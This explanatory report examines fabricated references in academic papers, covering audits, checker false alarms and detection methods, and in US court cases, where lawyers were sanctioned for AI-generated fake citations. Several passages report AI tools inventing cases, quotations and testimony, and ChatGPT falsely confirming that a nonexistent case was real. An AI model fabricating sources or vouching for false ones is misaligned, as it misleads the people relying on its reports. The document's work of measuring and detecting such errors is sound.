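A survey by Xu and colleagues helps explain why so many fake references get published. Of 94 researchers, 39 said they paste in reference data without checking it. Among the 75 who use AI tools, 13 cite AI-suggested papers without reading them. Only 30 respondents answered as reviewers; 23 of them do not check references thoroughly, and 24 have never suspected a fake one in a submission.

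The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through social media, so the exact percentages mean little. People also tend to overstate their own diligence, so their true habits may be worse. The researchers go too far when they say in their discussion that participants who used AI inserted more invalid citations, because the survey, as described, covered people's reported habits and did not include a check of their papers.

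Of the 94 people surveyed, 86 thought authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations. That is fair, but careful authors miss errors too. Topaz told 林 that the *Lancet* audit began after a chatbot inserted a false reference into a commentary Topaz was preparing for a journal. Topaz studies AI and had specifically checked the references, but missed the false one, which a journal editor caught.

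Most respondents supported an automatic check at submission, 66 of them strongly, and only three opposed it. Catching errors before publication matters because journals rarely correct them afterwards. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

### What large open indexes leave out

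The same audits also show how well a closed allowlist built from open indexes would cover what researchers cite. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex are among the largest such indexes, and 4.9% of references initially had no match in them. Some went unmatched only because the software had misread the title. Others were to websites and reports, which an allowlist of academic works would exclude. The share such an allowlist would actually miss is probably between 1.54%, the share still unmatched before the Google Scholar search, and 4.9%.

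A paper with 50 references would then lose about 0.8 to 2.5 sources on average. If the gaps fell at random, between 54% and 92% of such papers would lose at least one. The higher loss rate is almost the same as the 5% gap assumed in the earlier allowlist example.

An allowlist this complete would still exclude more genuine works than fabricated ones. At arXiv's fabrication rate of 0.39%, rejecting every unmatched reference would exclude roughly three genuine references for each fabricated one at the low end of the range of unmatched shares, and about 12 at the high end. The comparison is rough because the unmatched shares cover all four collections and several years.

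A narrower index would do much worse. In the *Lancet* audit, 23% of references had no PubMed ID, and Topaz and colleagues describe these as mostly websites, books and grey literature (reports and other documents issued outside normal academic publishing). A medical writing tool that could cite only PubMed would lose about 12 of the 51 references in an average paper. Some of those might be PubMed articles whose IDs were missing from the data, but a tool for writing clinical guidelines would almost certainly need government reports.

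These shares also overstate coverage. They count citations, so a paper cited 10,000 times has 10,000 times the weight of a report cited once. The share of distinct works missing from the indexes is almost certainly higher. Authors also tend to cite what they can find easily. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of those who answered prepare references with Google Scholar's citation button, so works that are hard to find online may already be missing from their papers.

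The gaps are probably not random. In *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, the ICLR papers missing from Semantic Scholar were mostly recent or rejected submissions that nobody had posted to arXiv. An allowlist's owner might not mind losing rejected papers, since they may want only reviewed work. Losing recent papers is more serious because a model's training data is least likely to include them, so users benefit most from a system that can look them up. An allowlist built from an open index would need frequent updates and a quick way for users to request genuine works that the index has not yet added.

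## What hand-checking shows about false alarms

When people search by hand for references that software has flagged in published papers, they usually find that most are genuine, and in one audit all of them were.

### An audit that its author overturned

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) examined 50 arXiv survey papers about AI. Software extracted 5,514 references from the PDFs, looked up any DOI or arXiv number, and searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the titles of the rest. It failed to match 939 references, or 17.0%, to any existing work. İlter called these references phantoms and concluded that nearly one in five citations led nowhere. The paper proposed a warning for any manuscript with a phantom rate above 5%, which more than half of the 50 surveys would have received.

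İlter later repeated the audit in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, using the LaTeX files from which authors produce their PDFs. None of the 939 flagged references was fabricated. İlter did find 13 fabricated references among 9,012 checkable ones, a rate of 0.14%, which is less than a hundredth of the original figure.

The first version describes its method in enough detail to suggest four causes of the false alarms. One is the pattern that the software used to find DOIs. It accepts digits, letters and several punctuation marks, including full stops, which DOIs can contain. The pattern is also greedy, meaning that it continues until it reaches a character it does not accept. If a reference ends with "doi:10.1145/3545945.3569759.", the pattern includes the last full stop, which only closes the sentence. The DOI belongs to a real paper on teaching programming, but with the extra character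 it leads nowhere, and the software records a dead link.

Invalid DOIs were common before chatbots. *Cleaning different types of DOI errors found in cited references on Crossref* describes an attempt to repair more than a million of them, collected from 2021 data. Some just had extra characters.

The software also made the opposite error and cut some DOIs short. In İlter's first audit, 29 of the 154 dead DOIs ended at "10.48550/ar", the beginning of every DOI issued by arXiv. A line break in the PDF could easily cause this. The first version lists these cases as extraction faults but still counts them as phantoms.

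Title matching produced far more false alarms. The software gave 737 of the 939 references a similarity score between 25% and 50%, with an average of 36.8%, and İlter blamed garbled text. Another possibility is that the software compared whole references with bare titles. The score depends on how many characters must change to turn one string into the other, as a share of the longer string. Turning a 220-character reference into the 80-character title it contains means deleting 140 characters, so even a perfect title would score only 36%. The published description doesn't confirm or rule out this explanation, but the average score is consistent with it.

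The remaining cause of false alarms is assuming that a work doesn't exist because a search found no record of it. The software searched only two indexes, and AI surveys often cite blog posts, technical reports and code repositories. İlter classed 48 references as pure hallucinations because nothing in either index resembled them, but these weren't fabrications either.

The phantom rate barely changed over 16 months, which should have raised doubts from the start. İlter interpreted this as a stable equilibrium between AI-assisted writing and peer review, but the large audits of published papers all found that fabrication was increasing. One would expect a constant rate if most of the flags came from software faults.

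The first audit also seems to have missed the real fabrications. At a rate of 0.14%, its 5,514 references would have included about eight fabricated ones, and it flagged none of them. Flagging 17% of the references at random would have caught one or two on average.

Nine of the 13 fabrications in the re-audit were chimeric, which helps explain the misses. The first version accepted any reference whose DOI or arXiv number worked, without checking that it led to the right paper. An automatic comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine chimeras. Cleaner data can eliminate false alarms without making a checker much better at finding fabrications.

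### How many flags survive a search by hand

Other teams had people check the flags before publishing a count. For *HalluCitation Matters*, three researchers took 741,656 references from 17,842 computational linguistics papers. They kept those that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the field, then flagged 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers, whose titles did not closely match a record. They searched for the flagged references by hand, moving on to the next paper once they confirmed a fabrication. In total, 295 papers had at least one confirmed fabrication.

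*Testing Our Foundations*, the computing-education study, began with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021. The researchers selected 225 whose titles matched a real paper but whose listed authors looked wrong, and 239 that cited a computing-education venue but had no title match in Semantic Scholar. They searched for all 464 and confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that a commercial tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and the journal's news team checked the top 100. The team found that 65 cited at least one apparently nonexistent work, cleared 22 and could not decide about 13.

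| Audit | What people checked | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Testing Our Foundations* | References | 464 | 30 | 6.5% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Papers with a flagged reference | 2,950 | 295 | 10.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | References | 2,530 | 739 | 29.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | The most suspicious publications | 100 | 65 | 65% |

The first two rows use different units, because a paper counts as confirmed if any one of its flagged references is fabricated. The published counts allow a rough conversion from papers to references. Each of the 295 confirmed computational linguistics papers has at least one fabricated reference, so at least 295 of the 4,104 flagged references (7.2%) were fabricated. If every flag in those papers was correct, the total would be 822 (20%). Even the lower percentage is slightly above the computing-education figure.

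The 65% in the last row is high because the team checked only the worst cases. The shares also depend on the definition used. Xu and colleagues' share falls to 24% without the real works that had seriously wrong details.

*How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) reports a similarly low share in an audit of Dutch universities, where fewer than one in ten of the references checked by hand were fabricated. Before the hand check, software had searched four databases and the web for each of these references.

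These low shares don't necessarily mean that the software was bad. Xu and colleagues used the same checker on references written by 13 language models, and it could not match about half of them to a real work. They examined 400 of the unmatched references by hand and found that the checker had flagged 392 of them (98%) correctly. In published papers, it wrongly flagged fewer than one genuine reference in 1,000, but only 29% of its flags were right. That share is lower almost entirely because fabricated references are much rarer in published papers than in the models' output.

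### Several flags in one paper

A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to contain a fabrication, as the counts in *HalluCitation Matters* show.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers checked | Papers with a confirmed fabrication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| Two | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| Three | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| Four or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |

The chance that a paper contains a fabrication inevitably rises somewhat with the number of flags, since each flag is another chance to be right. But if each flag independently had a 5% chance of being right, as in papers with one flag, a paper with four would have about a 20% chance of containing a fabrication. In fact, 61% of papers with exactly four flags contained one, so fabricated references tend to occur in the same papers.

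An editor with little time could therefore start with the papers that have the most flags. Checking only those with at least four would have reduced the number of papers to check from 2,950 to 77, but found just 59 of the 295 affected ones. Checking those with at least two would have found 172 (58%) with about a quarter of the work.

Veerbeek used the second cutoff and checked by hand only articles with at least two untraceable references. Veerbeek found 748 fabricated references in 208 articles. If Dutch articles resemble the computational linguistics papers, the cutoff excluded roughly four in ten affected articles. Veerbeek acknowledges that the true number is probably higher.

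A cluster of flags does not prove fabrication, though. In one of İlter's surveys, the first audit classed 58.8% of the references as phantoms, but none of those was fabricated. Faulty extraction can spoil a whole reference list. *HalluCitation Matters* avoided some of this by using one program to locate the reference list before passing it to GROBID, a widely used program that splits references into fields. On its own, GROBID sometimes found only about ten references in a paper that had 50, because it failed to follow the list onto a new page. A cutoff that works with one extraction program may not work with another.

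### Why genuine references look fake

The computing-education researchers recorded the causes of their false alarms in the most detail. Their software flagged 1,278 references because the listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's record. It had linked 450 of these references to the wrong work, for example by matching a cited blog post to a paper with a similar title. The researchers sorted the other 828 by hand.

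| What the researchers found | References |
|---|---|
| The publisher's data had garbled a reference that was correct in the PDF | 229 |
| Authors were missing, added or in the wrong order | 225 |
| The reference was an acceptable variant of the record | 188 |
| The source was a working-group or similar report, which people cite in many ways | 150 |
| The author had made a typo or another small slip | 22 |
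| The reference used an unusual substitute for "et al." | 14 |

The largest group consists of the publisher's errors. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar", apparently because of the "ñ". A checker that relied on this data could blame an author for the publisher's mistake. Names with accents are presumably more likely to be garbled this way than plain English ones.

Even among the 225 references with author errors, most were not fabrications. The most common error by far was a missing author. For example, one reference to a brain-imaging study of how people write code carelessly omits two of the study's six authors, the second and third, but the four names it lists are correct.

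Indexes also contain errors. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a Semantic Scholar record whose title stops at "large language models for natural", leaving out "language generation tasks". Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both omitted the first author of an OpenAI report. A strict comparison with these records could flag a correct citation and would accept one that copied the error.

Some genuine works are hard to find. Veerbeek lists publications from before the internet, book chapters behind paywalls, conference papers without their own index entries, and articles still marked "submitted" or "forthcoming". Translated titles are also a problem, because the index may hold only the original. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports the same difficulty with non-English journals in PubMed Central. To limit it, the researchers excluded journals and other venues that appeared fewer than ten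 times in references before 2023. This probably removed many false alarms, but it also makes their estimate a poor guide to fabricated references to small regional journals.

Human checkers struggle with these journals too. Some of the 13 publications that *Nature*'s team could not resolve cited regional journals in other languages. Researchers who rely on that literature are more likely to be falsely accused, and a checker who cannot read the language may not be able to clear them.

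Reference-management software may also introduce errors that look like a language model's. Veerbeek found references with the correct authors, journal, volume and page numbers but a substantially different title. When the team contacted several of the researchers, it found causes other than a language model, including faults in this software. Veerbeek excluded all such cases from the count.

### Which fabrications look most genuine

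The opposite problem is a fabricated reference that passes for a genuine one. Ansari assigned each of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS references a main and a secondary type, and rated how hard each main type is to detect.

| Type | Main type | Secondary type | Difficulty, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text left in | 2 | 4 | Trivial |
| Everything invented | 66 | 1 | Easy |
| Invented title that suits the field | 1 | 63 | Medium |
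| Real and false details mixed | 27 | 3 | Hard |
| Working identifier for a different paper | 4 | 29 | Very hard |

Even the cases that were easy to spot passed peer review. One of the two placeholder references credits its paper to "Firstname Lastname and Others". How easy a case is to spot matters only if someone checks the references.

Ansari's main conclusion is that every fabrication combined several forms of deception. But the method required a secondary type for every reference, which made this result almost inevitable. The sample also includes only references that GPTZero's software had flagged and its staff had confirmed. It leaves out fabrications that the software missed, so the convincing types may be more common than the table suggests. Ansari also classified all the references alone.

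The table is still useful for choosing a check. Across the two columns, 33 of the 100 references had an identifier belonging to another paper. Veerbeek's first step checked only that a DOI existed, so the Dutch audit would have missed any fabricated reference with another paper's DOI.

Software can easily catch borrowed identifiers by comparing titles, although Ansari rates them the hardest to detect. References with a real title and partly false authors are harder for both people and software to catch. Much of what is wrong in one of Ansari's examples could be mistaken for carelessness. It cites MuSR, a real test of reasoning in language models, but omits two of its authors, adds someone who did not write it and names the wrong conference.

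Of the 30 fabrications in *Testing Our Foundations*, 13 were wholly invented and 17 attached false details to a real title. All 17 included invented author names, but seven also named at least one real author. A checker that accepts a reference when a single name matches would miss those seven. A similar tolerance might explain why author comparison performed so poorly in İlter's re-audit.

A stricter rule would catch more, but it would also flag the many honest references with missing authors. It would probably be better to treat the two errors differently. A missing name is weak evidence of fabrication because people often leave names out, while a name that does not belong to the paper is stronger evidence, since all 17 of these chimeras had one. Even then, the researchers point out that an author may have legally changed their name since publication.

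### What reduces false alarms, and what it costs

Working from source files removes the errors that come from reading a PDF. The main drawback is that many documents have no usable source file. Even on arXiv, where many authors upload LaTeX, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* could take only about 70% of references from source files and had to extract the rest from PDFs. Publishers and courts that receive only PDFs would have to ask authors and lawyers for source files.

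Source files can also cause problems. Badalova and Mayr found that some checkers are sensitive to the formatting of BibTeX, the format LaTeX users usually store references in. The publisher's records in the computing-education study show that structured data is not always cleaner than a PDF. An editor should ask for the file the author used, not a later conversion.

The benefit of switching from PDFs to source files depends on how bad the PDF extraction was. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* compared the two methods on 2,201 papers available in both formats. On average, more than 85% of the references found by at least one method were found by both. With a good extraction program, switching to source files might therefore make a much smaller difference than it did for İlter.

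Searching several indexes confirms genuine works that a single index lacks. It takes longer and can cost money; Xu and colleagues had to search Google Scholar through a commercial intermediary. Kim and colleagues' benchmark showed that it also gives a chimera more chances to match, so anyone who adds indexes should also compare the other fields.

An "unresolved" verdict lets a checker avoid calling a reference invalid when they can't tell whether it is, but it makes the result less definite. Depending on what the 13 unclear publications contained, between 65 and 78 of *Nature*'s 100 publications had an invalid reference.

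An "unknown" verdict helps only if people don't later count those references as nonexistent. The first version of İlter's audit sensibly labeled 1,780 references "unknown", but then assumed that 30% of them did not exist. This raised its estimate from 17.0% to 26.7%, and it described 17.0% as probably a minimum. The re-audit showed that the estimate should have been lowered instead.

Leaving the final decision to a person does the most to protect authors, but it also takes the most work. If Xu and colleagues' sixteen assistants worked full time during their month of checking, they spent about an hour on each flag, including a second look. If they gave it only a tenth of their time, they spent about six minutes, close to the five minutes assumed in the earlier illustration. According to Naddaf and Quill, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000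 for manual checks. Those checks would take 900 hours at six minutes each, or 9,000 hours at an hour each, which is more than four years of full-time work for one person.

Veerbeek reduced this work by having a language model with web search look for each cited work. If the model found the work, the reference passed; otherwise it went on to the manual stage. The model could pass a fabricated reference, which nobody would then check.

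That seems a reasonable trade when the alternative is to let a model decide which references are fabricated. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, with web search turned on, to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average, the models accepted only 15 of the valid ones and caught 23 of the invalid ones, which is worse than guessing. The best models in Kim and colleagues' later benchmark did far better than these 2025 models, but a human still needs to check their judgments.

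A second reviewer further protects against false alarms. The computing-education researchers removed any candidate for which the first reviewer found a credible record, then had a second person search for the rest. Since most candidates turned out to be genuine, only a minority needed a second search. Contacting the author takes even less work, and in the Dutch audit it explained several references that database searches could not.

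## Court sanctions over fabricated citations

A court can order whoever filed a faulty citation to explain, often under oath, where it came from, which the teams that audited published papers could not do. Court records are therefore some of the best evidence of how false citations get past the people who sign for them. In several cases, the lawyer had used a tool built on a closed legal database.

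### Charlotin's database

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from courts and tribunals around the world. A decision qualifies if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on material the AI made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

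The list contained 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

Most US entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on October 12, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by that date.

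The quarterly number of cases may have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

However, some of the decline probably reflects delay, because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. The list had only 712 of those in late December 2025, so about a quarter were added later. If a quarter of the third-quarter decisions were also still missing, the true figure would be about 500, and there would be no decline yet.

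The database also can't show how common the problem is. It contains only errors that somebody noticed and a judge wrote about, so it omits false quotations that both sides and the judge missed, and invented cases that a lawyer withdrew before anyone ruled on them. Invented cases are easier to notice than distorted ones, so the database probably overstates their share of the errors. Nobody can calculate a rate either, because the number of filings that involve AI is unknown.

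This may be why informed people disagree about how serious the problem is. In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better". In November, Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

Not every entry involves a sanction, either. Among the 587 entries for US lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000. Many of the other decisions contain only a warning.

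### Asking an AI to check an AI

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first of these cases to attract wide attention. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited seven nonexistent cases, by Elrod's count. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. According to Judge Castel's opinion, one of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese*, one of the nonexistent cases, was real, and it answered that it was. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated.

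Searching for the case names in any large legal database would have exposed the fabrications in minutes. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty after finding that the lawyers acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and misleading the court.

A California lawyer made a similar mistake in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025). The lawyer drafted an appeal, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, ran the result through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed it without reading it again. The appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated and that a few of the cited cases did not exist. Using different programs was better than asking ChatGPT to check itself, but the lawyer still needed to open the cases.

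The court fined the lawyer $10,000. It declined to award the opponents their legal fees, partly because they had not alerted it to the fabrications.

### Fifteen invented cases in a winery dispute

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, led to much heavier penalties. The Washington State Bar Association article *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that three briefs filed over five months contained 15 invented cases and eight false quotations. They came from an unidentified AI tool, and one of the clients may have helped generate them. The court found that the lawyers had not checked the citations with a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a case.

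When the fabrications came to light, the lawyers did not explain them but offered to file a correction if the other side asked for sanctions. Vaquill adds that they had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup.

The judge struck the briefs, permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. The fine matches the rates an Oregon appeals court had recently set, $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation. With the other side's legal fees, the total reached $110,204, the largest sum Vaquill found for a US lawyer's case.

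The court also sanctioned the local lawyer who had worked with the out-of-state lead lawyer. Law360's case page, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky et al*, reports a sanction of about $14,000 in March 2026 for failing to catch the fake citations in a motion. A second lawyer doesn't provide a second check on citations without reading them.

### When the judge is the first to notice

Litigation might catch false citations more reliably than peer review does, because an opponent has a strong incentive to find them. The opponent did so in *Mata*, but in several later cases the judge or the judge's staff appears to have found the errors first.

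One of these was *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which arose from an incident at a Tennessee town's fireworks show. Judge Bush (2026) wrote the opinion for the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. The court itself found the false citations, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees* (2026).

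LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* explains that they included nonexistent cases, real cases without the quoted words, and real cases that did not support the point they were cited for. The two lawyers had to pay $15,000 each, along with the other side's legal fees on appeal and double its costs.

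The judges in *Whiting* made no express finding that AI had produced the citations, so the case does not belong in a count of how often AI tools invent cases. It is still as useful as the other cases as evidence about checking, because the same searches would have exposed the fake citations whether a person or an AI wrote them.

A federal judge in Pennsylvania found eight places where lawyers had misquoted authorities, cited them for points they did not support, or relied on decisions from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge began drafting an order about sanctions but waited to see how opposing counsel would respond (Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026).

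The adversarial check is weakest when both sides rely on the same kind of tool. In June 2026, a judge in Mississippi removed lawyers from both sides after finding that both had used AI in their arguments (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). The judge called it "an unusual scenario", but it may become more common as more lawyers use AI to write their briefs.

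### United States v. Farris

The most informative case about a closed legal tool is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and was appealing a sentence increase for playing a leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had practiced for 40 years without being disciplined.

A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours and repeated the process for the reply brief. He admitted that he had not adequately checked the software's output.

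The judges first became suspicious because the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they read the brief closely, they found three faulty citations, all to real sources.

The first citation was to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines. The brief quoted it as stating that "mere presence or knowledge of the offense" does not make someone a participant, but the commentary does not contain the quotation.

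The second was to *United States v. Washington*, a real decision from 2013. The brief said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase and quoted a line about people who merely facilitate an offense. The quotation was false, and the court had upheld the increase. The brief cited page 985, and the judges cited pages 983 and 984 for the real holding, so a reader could have found the holding by turning back a page or two.

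The third citation, to *United States v. Anthony* (2002), also came with a false quotation. The brief said the court had thrown out an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone. The defendant had actually conceded being a supervisor, and the court threw out the increase because of a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal.

| Faulty citation | Looking up the source | Searching it for the quotation | Checking the outcome | Reading the reasoning |
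|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines commentary | Finds nothing wrong | Catches the false quotation | Does not apply | Catches the false quotation |
| *Washington* | Finds nothing wrong | Catches the false quotation | Catches the false outcome | Catches both errors |
| *Anthony* | Finds nothing wrong | Catches the false quotation | Finds nothing wrong | Catches the false quotation and the false reason |

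A record lookup would have passed all three, but a text search for the quotations would have caught them, and software can run that search in seconds. Westlaw holds the full text of both decisions, so a product connected to it could in principle have checked the quotations against that text before Howe saw the draft.

*Anthony* is the hardest of the three to catch on a quick read. The brief was right about how the case ended, so someone who checked only that might have moved on. The text search would have flagged the citation only because the draft put the invented words in quotation marks. If the draft had paraphrased the claim instead, a person would have had to read the court's reasoning to catch the error.

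*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which opponents pointed out fabricated quotations in a brief revised with AI. The lawyer responded by filing a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. This made the brief harder to check by machine without making it more accurate.

*Farris* fits the pattern that Magesh and colleagues found in their tests of closed legal tools, where most of the errors they described concerned real law, but it is a single case. The opinion relies on Howe's admission that AI produced the quotations and does not examine how CoCounsel generated them. The software may have searched Westlaw's database and misreported the results, or it may have written parts of the draft without retrieving the cases. If it did not retrieve them, it was not really working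 as a closed allowlist when it made the errors.

In *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*, Berman (2026) calls hallucinations "old news" but singles out *Farris* because it involved a major legal AI program. Lawyers may well have been less careful with such a program than with a general chatbot. Howe told the court that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had not used it for an appeal brief before.

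The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision because of his former lawyer's errors.

### Other cases involving closed legal tools

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, a lawyer prepared an outline using Google's Gemini, CoCounsel, and Westlaw's AI research tool. Lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, used the outline in a ten-page brief without checking its citations. Michael Wilner, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, looked up two of the authorities and found that one did not exist and the other did not contain the quoted passage.

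Wilner's order, filed in the Central District of California (2025), includes sworn statements in which the lawyers list every error they found in the brief. Readers can therefore sort the errors by the check that would have caught each one.

| Error in the *Lacey* brief | Number | Simplest check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 2 | Looking up the citation |
| Words wrongly presented as a quotation from a real case | 6 | Searching the decision for the words |
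| Wrong page number only | 2 | Opening the decision at the cited page |

A lookup would have caught only two of the ten errors. Most of the false quotations expressed legal principles that the lawyers considered generally correct, so a reader who knew the subject might not have found them suspicious. Wilner didn't accept this as an excuse. He wrote that the brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had nearly included the fake material in an order.

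When Wilner asked about two citations, the lawyers replaced both within hours but refiled the brief with about six errors still in it. A known error is a good reason to check the rest of the document, particularly since the audits of computational linguistics papers found that fabricated references tend to cluster.

*Lacey* is weaker evidence than *Farris* against closed tools. The lawyer who wrote the outline could not say whether one of the three programs had produced the errors or he had introduced them while copying his notes. Gemini, a general AI system, could have been the source of both invented cases.

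K&L Gates had blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel without special training. That rule did not help, because another firm had emailed the outline and nobody asked how it had been written. A list of approved tools applies only to the people who have to follow it, whereas checking the finished brief would have caught the errors wherever they came from.

Wilner rejected the briefs and denied the plaintiff's request for evidence. The two firms had to pay $31,100, with $26,100 going to Wilner's fees and $5,000 to the other side's legal costs. Wilner did not sanction any individual lawyer because their apologies were full and sincere.

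*Fletcher v. Experian*, the case in which Elrod described the problem as getting worse, shows the risk of taking a lawyer's word about the source of an error. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, found 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, first said she had relied on public versions of the cases, and later named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex.

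The judges found none of the false quotations in the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, and Google Scholar has no summaries. Casetext, which became part of CoCounsel, and vLex both offer generative AI, but the judges did not determine whether either had produced the errors. They concluded that Hersh had used AI for most or all of the brief and had misled them about it, and ordered her to pay $2,500.

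In *Gharavi v. Google* (2026), by contrast, the court accepted the lawyer's explanation and declined to impose sanctions. Charlotin's entry for the case lists one nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case, which the court attributed to the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law, another commercial legal database. It is unclear from the entry whether an AI feature invented the case or the database contained a bad record. Either way, this is a rare example of a court tracing a nonexistent case to a closed legal source.

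The database has more such cases, but most entries don't name the tool used. Vaquill found that 321 of the 587 entries for US lawyers list the tool as "Implied" and 145 list it as "Unidentified". Only 117 name a specific tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

Legal products therefore appear in about a quarter to a third of the entries that name a tool. Such cases are not isolated, but they don't give an error rate for the products, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one. The named tools may also be unrepresentative, since a lawyer facing sanctions might blame a respected legal database rather than admit to using a free chatbot. Hersh's list of sources shows how unreliable such an account can be.

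### How many errors a lookup would catch

Charlotin sorts the errors in each decision by type, so the database gives a rough idea of how many a record lookup could catch. Fifty of its entries cover decisions dated January 9 to 23, 2026.

| Errors listed in the entry | Self-represented people | Lawyers, including one prosecutor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invented material | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Invented material and misreported real sources | 11 | 10 | 21 |
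| Only misreported real sources | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

If courts had run a lookup on every filing that compared names as well as page numbers, it should have raised at least one flag in 47 of the 50 cases. But 24 of the 50 also contained an error that somebody could find only by opening the source.

Counting individual errors gives a similar result. The 50 entries list 154 errors, of which 92 are invented sources, nearly all of them cases. The other 62, or 40%, are 22 false quotations, 38 misrepresented sources and two uses of overturned law. These counts are approximate. For *Mata*, for example, Charlotin lists ten fabricated items, while Elrod counts seven nonexistent cases.

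A lookup would probably miss a larger share of the errors in filings generally than of those in the database. An opponent who searches for an invented case and finds nothing knows that something is wrong, while a distorted holding may look like ordinary advocacy. Judges may also stop checking once they have found enough invented cases to reject a brief.

Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements about real cases. *Fletcher* supports this, since checking that the cited cases exist would have caught none of its 21 errors. Of the 16 false quotations, 15 were attributed to real cases and one to the opponent's brief. Four of the five other misstatements concerned real cases, including one in which the court had affirmed a penalty that the brief said it had reversed. The fifth concerned the history of the lawsuit.

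Only three of the 50 cases in the January entries had no invented material, which suggests that this change had not gone far by then, at least among the errors that courts noticed. Courts had already seen false quotations from real sources by July 2025, when Judge Nardacci (2025), in *Kaur v. Desso*, sanctioned a lawyer for an AI-drafted filing with fabricated quotations from the legal authorities it cited. Better models and legal tools would probably eliminate invented cases first, so later entries may look more like *Fletcher* and *Farris*.

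Some errors concern the facts of a case rather than the law. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Even a complete database of cases can't catch that, so somebody has to compare the brief with the trial record, which may run to thousands of pages and exist only in the court's files.

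### The signer's duty to verify

Courts have dealt with these cases mostly under rules that predate chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Appeals courts have similar powers. Elrod wrote that AI may be new but "the same sanctions rules apply".

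The Sixth Circuit applied the same reasoning to closed legal tools in *Farris*. Citing the study by Magesh and colleagues, the judges wrote that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". They required lawyers to check every citation. Howe's sources were all real, but the judges said this did not excuse him, because the quotations and arguments were false.

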